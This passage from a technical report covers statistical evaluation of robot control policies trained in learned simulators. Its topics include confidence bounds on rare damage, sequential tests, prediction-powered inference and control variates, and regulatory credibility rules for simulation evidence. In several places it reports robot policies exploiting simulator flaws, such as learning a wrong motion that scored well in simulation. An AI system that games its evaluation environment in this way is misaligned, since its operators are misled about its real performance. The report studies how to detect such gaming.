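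Choosing among several finished policies causes the same problem, because the winner's score is partly luck. Vincent and colleagues prove that if each of m policies has its own limit with confidence 1 − δ, the confidence in the lowest of those limits may be only (1 − δ)ᵐ, which is 36% for 20 policies at 95%. To get back to 95%, the engineers would need 99.74% confidence for each policy, or about 5,965 episodes without damage for each of the 20. They would need far fewer episodes if they chose the policy using other evidence, such as simulated scores and a few real trials, and then ran 2,995 new episodes with that policy alone.

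### Looking at results along the way

If the rule allows no failures, the engineers can stop the test at the first damaged parcel, because the policy has already failed. Extending the test instead raises the chance of passing a policy that damages too many parcels. Suppose they plan 2,995 episodes, see one damaged parcel, and decide to continue to 4,742 and apply the rule that allows one. Either rule alone would pass a policy with a damage rate of 1 in 1,000 about 5% of the time. A team willing to accept a policy that meets either rule would pass this one about 7.6% of the time, and further extensions would raise that figure.

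A sequential test allows for these looks from the start. STEP, the method that Snyder and colleagues propose, compares two policies by success or failure:

1. The team fixes the error rate α and the maximum number of trials per policy.
2. It runs one trial of each policy and updates three numbers: the successes of the first, the successes of the second, and the trials so far.
3. A precomputed rule assigns those numbers to one of three decisions: the new policy is better, the old one is better, or continue.
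4. If the trials run out first, the test gives no verdict.

STEP's stopping rule limits the chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better to α over the whole sequence of trials, whatever the two true success rates are. Within that limit, it makes the stopping regions as large as possible, so a clear difference ends the test early. In simulated and real robot experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods, and it helped most when the policies' success rates were close.

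At the depot, STEP could show whether the optimised policy sorts more parcels than the old controller. It is less useful for comparing damage, because when both policies damage parcels very rarely, nearly every pair of trials is a tie and the test would need an enormous number of pairs. Even if the new policy damaged fewer parcels than the old controller, that would not show that it meets the limit of 1 in 1,000.

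### What the same formula means for simulated episodes

Applied to simulated episodes, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit on the rate of damage in the simulator. A million episodes cost almost nothing to run and, if none causes damage, give a limit of about 3 in a million. That limit carries over to the depot only if the simulator exactly represents the randomness that the robot will meet. Vincent and colleagues state this condition when they say that their bounds apply to learned simulators, including generative world models.

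They also provide a version for imperfect simulators. If the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by no more than some amount, the engineers add that amount to the limit. Suppose they can show that the simulator understates the damage rate by no more than two percentage points. The limit is then just over 2%, about twenty times the tolerated rate, and more simulated episodes won't lower it. To bring it below 0.1%, they would have to know the simulator's error on this policy to within a tenth of a percentage point, and finding that out takes thousands of real trials. (Simulated episodes can still help to narrow an interval when engineers pair them with real ones, which is the subject of the next section.)

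Vincent and colleagues point out that the formula works just as well when the episodes come from a physical robot. The condition is then that later operation resembles the trials.

### Real tests of policies trained in learned simulators

A well-known early test was on DIII-D, an experimental fusion machine in San Diego that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. A tearing instability in the plasma can end an experiment abruptly. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues fitted a neural network to records of past experiments, trained a controller against its predictions and ran the controller on the real machine. The controller kept the estimated risk of an instability below a chosen threshold. This was good evidence that the approach can work on expensive hardware, but time on such a machine is scarce, and even five runs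 without a failure would leave a 95% upper confidence limit of 45% on the failure rate.

Robot arms allow more trials. Sharma and colleagues tested their policy on four tasks that were not in its training set, using AutoEval, a public platform that automatically evaluates policies on real robots. Average success rose from 28.5% before training in the learned simulator to 67.5% afterwards. A policy trained in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator, averaged 45%, even though its training had included virtual copies of the test scenes. The SIMPLER policy was still better at closing the drawer, with 74% success compared with 62%.

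In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies for two arms, a precise Franka Panda and a cheaper AgileX Piper with noisier position readings. They started some simulated rollouts just before the point where the policy usually fails, so the simulator had less time to drift. The table compares their average success rates on real robots with those from *VLAW*, *World-VLA-Loop*, and Sharma and colleagues.

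| Study | Robot | Tasks | Trials per task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | WidowX | 4 | 50 | 28.5% | 67.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Franka | 3 | 30 | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Piper | 3 | 30 | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| *VLAW* | Franka | 5 | 50 | 46.0% | 86.8% |
| *World-VLA-Loop* | Franka | 2 | 30 | 20.0% | 51.7% |

Most of these gains are too large to be luck. The Piper result is less certain because the gain is only about twice its standard error, and the evidence from single tasks is weaker still. Success at folding a towel, for example, rose from 3 trials in 30 to 6. In *WoVR*, Jiang and colleagues chose their starting policy by testing several saved versions on the real robot, and reported the score of the best one. This probably inflated the "before" score, so the true gain may be slightly larger than the table shows.

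These tests are weak safety evidence, though. The best average still leaves about 13 failures in every 100 trials, and the scores don't measure how many of those did damage. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out failures. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained the policy on simulated rollouts that began from the camera image of the test scene. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, with a reported standard error of zero, but performance on other tasks generally fell. If the 100% score means 50 successes in 50 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

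Engineers should watch the trials as well as count the successes. In the first round of *World-VLA-Loop*, the policy for pushing a cube into a dustpan exploited the simulator's poor modelling of some movements and learned to move in front of the cube instead. Its real success rate still rose from 27% to 40%, so someone reading only the scores would have missed the problem.

Results labelled "real" do not always come from a physical robot. *World-VLA-Loop* explains that the training curves for its "real-world" tasks come from the learned simulator, and only the final scores come from the robot. Jiang and colleagues plot success in the learned simulator against success in a "real environment", which is LIBERO, the hand-built simulator. The plot is still useful because it shows success in the learned simulator continuing to rise while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The gap narrowed after the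 team refitted the learned simulator with rollouts from the improved policy.

### Rollouts for fitting and rollouts for testing

Real rollouts are the scarcest resource in this work, and most of them go to improving the simulator. In tests on physical robots, Jiang and colleagues trained the simulators on 930 rollouts, with 120 per task on the Franka and 180 to 210 per task on the Piper. They scored the final policies on 180 separate trials, which makes them a fair test of those policies. However, the simulators had never been fitted to the final policies' behaviour. All 930 training rollouts came from earlier versions of the policy, and the team skipped the refitting step on real robots because collecting more data would have taken too long.

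*VLAW* refits the simulator in each round. The robot runs the current policy 50 times per task, the team fits the simulator to those runs, and the policy then learns from 500 simulated episodes per task as well as its real successes. When the researchers replayed 20 interactions that had failed on the real robot, a simulator trained only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of them succeeding. That number fell to one after the simulator was also trained on the policy's own runs.

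According to the paper's appendix, each task had 50 evaluation trials because the team collected 50 rollouts per round, which suggests that the same runs were used to test the policy and to refit the simulator. Runs can serve both purposes, provided the team keeps track of the order. The first-round runs are a fair test of the first-round policy, which succeeded 74.4% of the time, because they happened after its training had finished. Once the team has used those runs to refit the simulator and train the second-round policy, they are no longer a fair test of the new policy. The second-round policy needs its own 50 runs per task, and its score of 86.8% is a fair estimate as long as nobody used those runs to train or choose the policy.

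*VLAW* also measures what the simulator contributed. A policy that learned only from its own successful real runs, with the same number of rollouts, reached 75.2%. The simulated episodes therefore added 11.6 percentage points. The rest of the improvement over the original 46.0% came from extra real data.

The depot's engineers should reserve episodes for the final test before using any for other work. If they can run 5,000 real episodes and their claim requires 2,995 without damage, about 2,000 are left for calibration, checking exploits and repairing the simulator. If they use 4,000 for that work, the remaining 1,000 can only support a claim that the damage rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

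### Rare harm and changing conditions

Showing that the arm contacts a person in no more than 1 in a million episodes would require about three million episodes without contact, or 1,500 shifts on one arm. By then the gripper, the cameras and probably the policy would have changed. Trials alone cannot support this claim, so the depot needs fences, light curtains and force limits that work whatever the policy does.

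Measuring how close the policy comes to harm gives more information per trial than counting accidents, and it can give an early warning. The engineers could record the highest grip force in each episode. Under a limit given by Vincent and colleagues, after 59 episodes the engineers can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future episodes will exceed the highest force recorded so far. This is reassuring if that force is well below what crushes a box. To lower the 5% to 1 in 1,000, they again need 2,995 episodes, so measuring force doesn't remove the need for many trials.

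All these limits hold only if conditions stay the same. Suppose the policy never damages a dry parcel but crushes 20% of wet ones, because wet cardboard gives way. In a dry week it completes 2,995 episodes without damage, and the limit calculated from them is correct, but only for dry parcels. In a rainy week, when one parcel in ten is wet, the policy damages 2% of all parcels, or 40 a shift.

Spreading the trials over several weeks and different shifts helps, because successive parcels on one afternoon share the same light and gripper pads, and often the same sender. Engineers should add separate tests for conditions they already know about. Sixty wet parcels without damage would put the upper limit on the damage rate for wet parcels at 4.9%. If 1% of parcels are wet over the year, they would then add at most about 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, half of the claimed maximum.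 They could still add about 0.5 points in a rainy week when 10% of parcels are wet.

### Staged exposure

The first real episodes are the most dangerous because nobody yet knows whether the policy depends on an exploit. Engineers can reduce the risk by giving the policy control in stages.

In shadow operation, the optimised policy receives the live camera images and computes its commands, but the old controller moves the arm. The engineers learn how often the new policy's commands differ from the old controller's, whether it ever commands a movement outside the limits, and whether it responds in time. If it proposes a fast sideways grasp for 300 of the 2,000 parcels in a shift, they know its results will depend mostly on those grasps. But because the old controller moves the arm, they can't see what the new policy's commands would have done or how it would have responded to the consequences.

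Next, the policy controls the arm at limited speed and force, first with dummy parcels and padding on the frame. This shows how the policy reacts to its own mistakes, at little risk. It can't show failures that appear only at full speed, such as the dropped parcels in the earlier fast-lift example. Limiting the gripper's force can also hide failures, because a gentle squeeze can't crush a box however badly the policy controls the gripper. A low force limit may also cause failures, such as parcels slipping out. The engineers should raise the limits in steps and count trials separately at each step. Only episodes at the final settings count towards the 2,995.

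The third stage is supervised use, in which the arm works at full speed on real parcels while a person watches with a stop button. A good supervisor prevents the events the engineers are trying to count. Suppose 2,995 episodes pass without damage, but the supervisor stopped the arm six times. The upper limit on the damage rate is 0.1% if none of those stops prevented damage, but about 0.4% if all six did, in which case the policy fails. The engineers should use the higher figure unless the recordings clearly show that a stop was unnecessary.

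The supervisor also can't prevent every accident. At 1.5 metres per second, the arm travels 75 centimetres in the half-second a person might take to react, and someone who has watched 2,000 uneventful episodes will probably react more slowly. Supervised use doesn't show what the policy does without help, either. If the supervisor clears away each dropped parcel, the policy may never have to work around one on the belt until it first runs alone.

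## Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Real trials take time and carry some risk, so the engineers will want to learn as much as possible from each one. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Astronomers can use it to estimate how many galaxies are spirals. People classify a small number of images, and a computer-vision model classifies those images and many more. Comparing the human and model labels on the images they share shows how to correct the model's total. At the depot, real episodes correspond to the human labels and simulated episodes to the model's.

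### The estimator

The method needs matched cases, in which the same policy faces the same starting conditions on the real belt and in the simulator. *PiL-World* (2026) creates such cases with a learned simulator. The real and simulated runs start from the same camera image and instruction, and in the simulated run the policy reacts to generated images. For the depot, the procedure would be:

1. Freeze the policy, the simulator and the judge that scores simulated episodes.
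2. Photograph 1,100 parcels as they arrive on the belt, and pick 100 of them at random.
3. Let the policy handle those 100 on the real belt, and leave the other 1,000 to the old controller.
4. Run the policy in the simulator from all 1,100 photographs.

For matched case i, let Yᵢ be the real result and Fᵢ the simulated one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let F′ⱼ be the simulated result for unmatched case j. With n matched cases and N unmatched ones, the estimate is

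V_PPI = (1/N) Σⱼ F′ⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ).

Suppose the policy succeeds in 90% of the 1,000 unmatched simulations. On the 100 matched parcels, it succeeds 88% of the time in the simulator and 70% on the belt. The engineers subtract this 18-point difference from the success rate in the unmatched simulations, which gives an estimate of 0.90 + (0.70 − 0.88) = 0.72.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is. All the parcels come from the same stream, so the two simulated averages cancel over many repetitions and leave the real success rate. The method also corrects for the judge's mistakes, as long as the same judge scores every simulated episode and people check the real parcels. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for matched real tests of both the simulator and the judge.

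### When the simulated cases help

An unbiased estimate can still be less precise than the real trials alone. The variance of this one is

Var(V_PPI) = Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n,

while the average of n real results has variance Var(Y)/n. If N is very large, the first term nearly vanishes, and the simulated cases help only if the difference Y − F varies less than Y does. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expands the variance of the difference as

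Var(Y − F) = σ_Y² + σ_F² − 2ρσ_Yσ_F,

where σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results and ρ is their correlation across matched cases. This is less than σ_Y² when

ρ > σ_F / (2σ_Y).

If the real and simulated results vary equally, their correlation across individual cases for one policy must exceed 0.5. A simulator can rank policies well and still predict poorly which parcels a given policy will drop.

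The table shows two ways the depot's 100 matched cases could produce 70 real successes and 88 simulated ones. The real trials alone would give a 95% margin of error of about ±9.0 points.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 70 | 66 |
| Success in the simulator only | 18 | 22 |
| Success on the belt only | 0 | 4 |
| Failure in both | 12 | 8 |
| Correlation | 0.56 | 0.30 |
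| Variance of the difference (real results: 0.21) | 0.148 | 0.228 |
| Margin after correction | ±7.8 points | ±9.5 points |

With an 18-point bias, at least 18 of the 100 predictions must be wrong. Simulator A makes the minimum 18 errors because it predicts every real success, but it narrows the margin by only about a point. The benefit disappears at about 23 errors. Simulator B makes eight more errors than A, so using it is worse than ignoring it.

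The engineers can also use the variance formula to plan how many trials to run, but they have to estimate the variance from a pilot first. For a margin of ±5 points, they would need about 230 matched cases with simulator A, or about 320 real trials without a simulator.

### Control variates and their intervals

An older technique, control variates, gives the simulated results an adjustable weight β:

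V_CV = (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − βFᵢ) + (β/N) Σⱼ F′ⱼ.

Setting β to 1 gives prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 gives the plain real average. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best β, the variance is

Var(V_CV) = [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)] Var(Y)/n.

This variance is never larger than that of the real average, so the 0.5 threshold no longer applies. The driving tests used a simulator that rebuilds recorded road scenes with neural networks. Its results correlated with the real ones at above 0.9, and the variance fell by 70% to 83%. For the nearest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 matched episodes and 781 simulated ones were as informative as about 807 real episodes.

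But nobody knows the best β in advance. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference that estimates this weight from the matched cases. With unlimited simulated cases and normally distributed data, PPI++ improves on the real average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 matched cases and 0.13 for 60. With a weaker correlation, estimating β adds more error than the simulated data remove.

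Using the same cases to choose β and to compute the estimate also introduces a bias and tends to make the interval too narrow. β is chosen to make those particular cases look most consistent, so their spread understates the real uncertainty. To remedy this, Mani and colleagues split the cases in half, use each half to choose β for the other, and average the two estimates. For 20 matched cases, splitting raises the required correlation to 0.35.

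In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested control-variate intervals on artificial data with a known average. With 100 matched cases, the intervals contained the true average less often than they should have as the number of simulated cases grew. This happened at the less strict confidence levels, where the intervals were narrowest. Engineers running a real test could not detect this problem, because they would not know the true average.

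Their own method, SureSim, sets β to 1 and computes the interval with a betting argument that is valid for any number of trials if the scores have known limits. For each candidate value of the average, it tracks an imaginary gambler who bets against that value at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. For a 90% interval, it rules out any value against which the gambler's money grows tenfold, because that happens at most 10% of the time in a fair game.

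### SureSim's results on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They put the models in ManiSkill3, a physics simulator, with a virtual copy of their robot and table. They scored each attempt between 0 and 1, with partial credit if the robot held the object securely but did not place it correctly.

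The first policy had learned from 200 human demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and was then tested on other objects. Each of the 60 paired trials was an average for one object over five starting positions, so the robot had to do 300 runs. Adding simulations of up to 700 more objects reduced the average width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Getting the same width from real trials alone would take roughly 82 objects.

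The second policy was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. They evaluated it twice, with and without a difficult starting position.

| Policy | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
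| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last row, the policy nearly always succeeded, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict, and its errors only added noise. Running more simulations could not have fixed this. Even in the four-position test, where simulation helped, the benefit levelled off within 5,000 simulated cases, because the uncertainty in the average difference between real and simulated results depends on the number of matched cases.

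The savings are credible but modest, and they were obtained under favourable conditions. Both policies had learned from human demonstrations, so neither had been optimised to exploit the simulator.

The additional simulated objects also came from a different collection, and they seem to have been harder. In the four-position test, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the matched objects and 0.772 on the additional ones. The method treats that gap as random variation, which lowers the estimate to about 0.78 even though the average real score was 0.825. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that their objects only approximate a random sample from one distribution.

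### A 2026 test with scanned scenes

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include the method in MetaFine, a framework for evaluating precise robot manipulation. They scanned a real workspace with a phone, loaded the scan into a simulator, and tested two policies on grasping an E-shaped block. For each policy, they ran 1,000 simulations, three separate sets of 20 matched cases, and 300 further real trials as a reference.

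| Policy | Real success in each set of 20 | Corrected estimates | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The corrected estimates vary much less than the real success rates across the three sets of 20 trials, but this is weak evidence that the correction helped. Three sets are too few to measure such a spread, and the study's counts suggest that the correction shouldn't reduce it. For π0.5, the real and simulated results disagreed in 19 of the 60 matched cases, and their correlation was about 0.32. The difference between them therefore has a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real results. In theory, the corrected estimates should vary by about 12 points from one set of 20 to the next, and the real success rates by only 10. For π0, the two should vary about equally.

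### Matched cases from learned simulators

MetaFine's scans change how the scene looks, but a conventional simulator still computes the physics. Published examples of prediction-powered inference with a learned simulator of the dynamics are hard to find, although several recent studies report the matched real and simulated results this method needs.

*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed the recorded actions of seven policies in a learned simulator, for 105 episodes in all. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.61 across policies, but the simulator reproduced only a third of the real successes. The reported rates imply that it showed success in three of the nine episodes that really succeeded and in seven of those that failed. Across all the episodes, the difference between real and simulated results would have a variance of 0.124,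 compared with 0.078 for the real results alone. Using the real trials to correct this simulator's estimate would therefore have given a less precise result than ignoring the simulator.

Learned simulators do have one practical advantage. Badithela and colleagues needed a 3D model of every object, but the depot's simulator can start from a photograph. The engineers can therefore draw matched and unmatched cases from the same stream of parcels.

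### Applying the method to an optimised policy

In the earlier example with five anchors, the optimised policy succeeded in 97% of simulated episodes and 55% of real ones. With enough matched cases, the estimate is still right, because 0.97 + (0.55 − 0.97) = 0.55. The method does not assume that the simulator is accurate for this policy or that the policy avoids exploiting the simulator's errors.

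If the policy exploits the simulator, simulated trials save few or no real ones. The real and simulated results must differ in at least 42 of every 100 matched cases, so the variance of their difference is at least 0.244, compared with 0.248 for the real results alone. Even if the simulator predicted every real success, it would save less than 2% of the real trials. If its few predicted failures were unrelated to the real ones, the variance of the difference would be about 12% higher than that of the real results. If an exploit works in every simulated episode, all the simulated results equal 1 and the estimate is just the average of the real results.

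Luo and colleagues tested control variates on a controller for a four-legged robot that had been trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Over 200 matched trials, simulated and real errors in following a commanded speed had a correlation of only 0.07, and control variates reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. The study does not show whether the correlation was low because the controller exploited flaws in the simulator.

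They then used some of the matched trials to learn a function that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This cut the variance by about 6%. They say doing the same without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure excludes the matched trials used to learn the function. With those included, the gain is equivalent to about 6% more tests.

The estimate is valid only if the matched cases come from the policy under test, because a simulator's bias can differ considerably between policies. For example, the fine-tuned video model that *PrimeSim* used for comparison underrated the strongest policy by 18 points and the third strongest by 12. A correction measured on the third strongest would therefore leave the strongest about six points too low. In the simulator that Li and colleagues compared with DreamTrue, the line through the results was about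 nine points too high for a policy that always fails and almost exact for one that always succeeds.

Luo and colleagues point out that logged results from an earlier policy can replace the simulated ones, provided the engineers match some of the logged results with new real runs of the current policy.

If the engineers leave fragile parcels out of the real trials but keep them in the large simulated sample, the correction will miss whatever the simulator gets wrong about them. The unmatched photographs also need to come from outside the policy's training set, because a policy that scores 97% from familiar starting images and 90% from new ones would otherwise get an estimate seven points too high.

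### Why rare damage is still out of reach

The same condition is very hard to meet when damage is rare, because the simulator's correct predictions of damage must outnumber its false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of every million real episodes cause damage. The variance of the real results is then about 0.001, and the variance of the difference between real and simulated results is roughly the share of episodes in which the simulator either misses damage or wrongly predicts it. If the simulator correctly predicts 400 of the 1,000 damaging episodes, it misses 600, so the correction helps only if the simulator raises fewer than 400 false alarms in the other 999,000 episodes.

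The engineers couldn't check this with 100 matched cases, because a set that size would include a damaging episode only about one time in ten. Most of the time, neither the belt nor the simulator would show any damage. The measured difference would then be zero in every case, so the estimate would equal the simulated damage rate, and a control-variate interval computed from the spread of those differences would look extremely precise. But the real trials would have shown only that the damage rate is below about 3%, and a type of damage that never occurs in the simulator would add nothing to the estimate.

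Luo and colleagues state that their method covers average performance and may not capture safety-critical concerns. In their driving test, for example, a precise average for the nearest distance to another car does not show how often the cars almost touch. A simulator can also get the average right while producing the wrong kinds of failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven learned simulators with reference environments and found that agreement on outcomes did not ensure that a simulator reproduced how a policy fails.

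The depot's engineers therefore still need 2,995 real episodes without damage to support their claim. Those episodes would also measure a 97% sorting rate to within about 0.6 points, so simulation would add little. Matched trials are more useful when real trials are scarce, for example when only 60 are available to estimate how well the policy sorts wet parcels.

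## What regulators and engineering standards require of simulation evidence

Measuring rare damage takes thousands of real episodes, so teams have a strong incentive to replace some of them with simulated ones. Makers of medical devices and automated vehicles have the same incentive, and standards bodies and regulators have published guidance on how they should justify the substitution. This guidance doesn't apply to a parcel-sorting arm, but it offers a method for deciding how much checking a simulator needs.

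### Scaling the evidence to the decision

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a standard for computational models of medical devices, called V&V 40 after "verification and validation". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds on the 2018 edition in its own recommendations to manufacturers, the FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Both rely on credibility assessment, which means judging whether a model is trustworthy enough for one particular decision. A manufacturer goes through these steps:

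1. State the question of interest, which is the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and scope in answering it.
3. Assess the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Set goals for the evidence, with stricter goals where the model risk is higher.
5. Collect the evidence and judge whether it meets the goals.

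ASME's standards fact sheet, *Modeling and Simulation*, says that a model's credibility should be "commensurate with the degree to which the model is relied on" and with the consequences of an incorrect decision.

IMAG, a US interagency group on modelling, gives the example of a company that simulates blood flow through a heart valve or pump to predict damage to the blood and the risk of clots. The simulation has limited influence if the company also measures blood damage in the laboratory. Without those measurements, the same simulation has much more influence and needs much better evidence.

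This method has no universal pass mark. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, describes the FDA's guidance as "not prescriptive" and says that a manufacturer can follow it by using V&V 40.

### Verification, validation and applicability

Verification checks that the software correctly solves the equations its designers chose. For a physics simulator, an engineer might halve the time step and confirm that the answer hardly changes. A learned simulator has no physical equations to solve, so verification covers less. The depot's engineers can check that the program reads motor commands in the right units and that the network gives the same output on different computers. A network could pass every such check and still predict that the gripper will hold a parcel it would actually drop.

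Validation compares the model's predictions with real measurements. According to Pathmanathan, V&V 40 implicitly assumes that these measurements come from prospective, well-controlled bench tests, which are physical experiments planned for the purpose. The depot's log is different because the old controller chose the actions and nobody designed the log to test the simulator. Guarded trials of the optimised policy are closer to bench tests.

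Applicability is the relevance of the validation evidence to the context of use. It matters most for a policy trained inside the simulator. In the earlier example, the simulator ranked the five anchor policies perfectly but overestimated the optimised policy by 42 points, so the ranking had little applicability to that policy. An engineer applying V&V 40 carefully would have to explain why results from the anchors should hold for a policy optimised to score highly in the simulator.

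### Two uses of the depot's simulator

Suppose the engineers have 20 candidate policies. In one plan, they use the simulator only to choose five for guarded trials with dummy parcels. They then pick one policy from those trials and run 2,995 new real episodes with it. In the other, they skip the real safety tests and approve a policy because it caused no damage in a million simulated episodes.

| | Screening candidates | Replacing real safety tests |
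|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which policies deserve time on the real belt? | Does this policy cause damage in no more than 1 in 1,000 episodes? |
| Context of use | Rank 20 policies and pass on five | Supply the only estimate of the damage rate |
| Model influence | Low for the safety decision | As high as it can be |
| Consequence of error | Wasted trials or a good policy lost | Damage in normal operation, with nothing to catch the mistake |
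| Evidence needed | Basic software checks and a reasonable ranking of policies with known real results | Accurate damage predictions for this policy, in all the conditions it will meet |

Screening can work with a fairly poor simulator. If the simulator lets through a policy that damages 1 parcel in 100, the real test has a 95% chance of exposing it within 300 episodes and is practically certain to expose it within 2,995. But the low consequence rating depends on the guards and dummy parcels. Without them, a policy that exploits the simulator could break something on its first real run.

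Replacing real tests with simulation requires much more evidence. If no damage occurs in the simulator, its error on this policy equals the real damage rate, so showing that the error is small enough takes the same 2,995 real episodes that the simulator was supposed to replace.

Reusing the simulator for later policies wouldn't spread the work of this comparison across them either. A new policy optimised in the same simulator may exploit different errors, so the old comparison has limited relevance to it.

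If a plan can't be achieved, IMAG advises redefining the context of use, which changes the risk and the evidence required. At the depot, the engineers could return to screening, or use the simulator to decide which parcel types to test first. They could also combine real episodes with simulation, but they would have to be clear about what the simulator contributes. If they ran 1,000 real episodes without damage, that would support a limit of about 3 in 1,000. Claiming to have met the limit of 1 in 1,000 would then depend on the simulator, which would still have a large influence on the decision.

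### The European Union's rules for automated driving

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type-approval (the official certification of a vehicle design) for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Unlike the FDA's guidance, it is binding law. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles that drive a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. It remains in force with amendments, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

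The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar services and situations. The depot's limit of 1 in 1,000 is absolute. Under an equivalent rule, the depot would instead check whether the new policy causes more damage than a human operator doing the same work.

Manufacturers may use simulation to support their case. According to Recital 5, authorities need criteria for judging a manufacturer's results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". A virtual toolchain is the set of models and software that produces the simulated tests. The European Commission sets out the criteria in Part 4 of Annex III, "Principles for credibility assessment for using virtual toolchain in ADS validation", where ADS means automated driving system. Part 4 covers the components of the assessment, the documents a manufacturer must provide for them and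 the structure of those documents. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published guidance on the regulation, with an appendix on this assessment.

Applicants must also describe how they validated the system, including the scenarios, methods and tools they chose, and state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. An approval authority or its technical service then assesses the system, so the manufacturer doesn't have the final say on whether its simulated results are good enough.

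### The United Nations rules and their status in late 2026

In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved two instruments that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The instruments fall under separate treaties and differ in legal status.

One is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, 12 parties established it by consensus on 24 June 2026, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. Three countries abstained. The regulation doesn't automatically become national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator,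 explains that each signatory is expected to begin incorporating some or all of it into its own rules. A signatory that decides it can't do so notifies the forum in writing.

The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The forum approved the text in June, and the United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's parties of the draft on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and it enters into force on adoption. As of early October 2026, it is not in force, and parties can object until about 30 January 2027.

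| Text | Kind of instrument | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASME V&V 40 | Engineering standard, recognised by the FDA | Published |
| FDA guidance | Recommendations to manufacturers | Final since November 2023 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding EU law | In force, as amended |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Shared rules for national adoption | Established 24 June 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval rules with mutual recognition | Awaiting the end of the objection period |

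Both UN texts require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the vehicle virtually, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after deployment. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence. For the depot, the main claim would be that at most 1 episode in 1,000 causes damage, and the safety case would have to show how each simulated and real test supports that claim.

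Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January 2026 draft required manufacturers to demonstrate the credibility of their simulation toolchains, track tests and real-world tests. Including physical tests is sensible because a test on an empty, dry track can also misrepresent normal use. The UN regulation on driver assistance already had an annex on principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains.

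These requirements leave much to judgement. A March 2026 session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), says the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, likewise finds no single bright-line performance metric. This flexibility lets regulators cover many kinds of vehicle, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same simulator.

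Officials are drafting guidance to make interpretation of the requirements more consistent. A May 2026 draft on GlobalAutoRegs covers simulation credibility frameworks "without introducing new obligations". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that the group working on testing considered several ways to explain criticality analysis, agreed on none and proposed deleting the passage. Earlier UN guidelines already cover the topic. The requirements may also change, since GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

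### Training and validating in the same simulator

To stop a policy from exploiting the same simulator errors in validation as in training, a rule would have to require validation in a simulator whose errors differ from the training simulator's.

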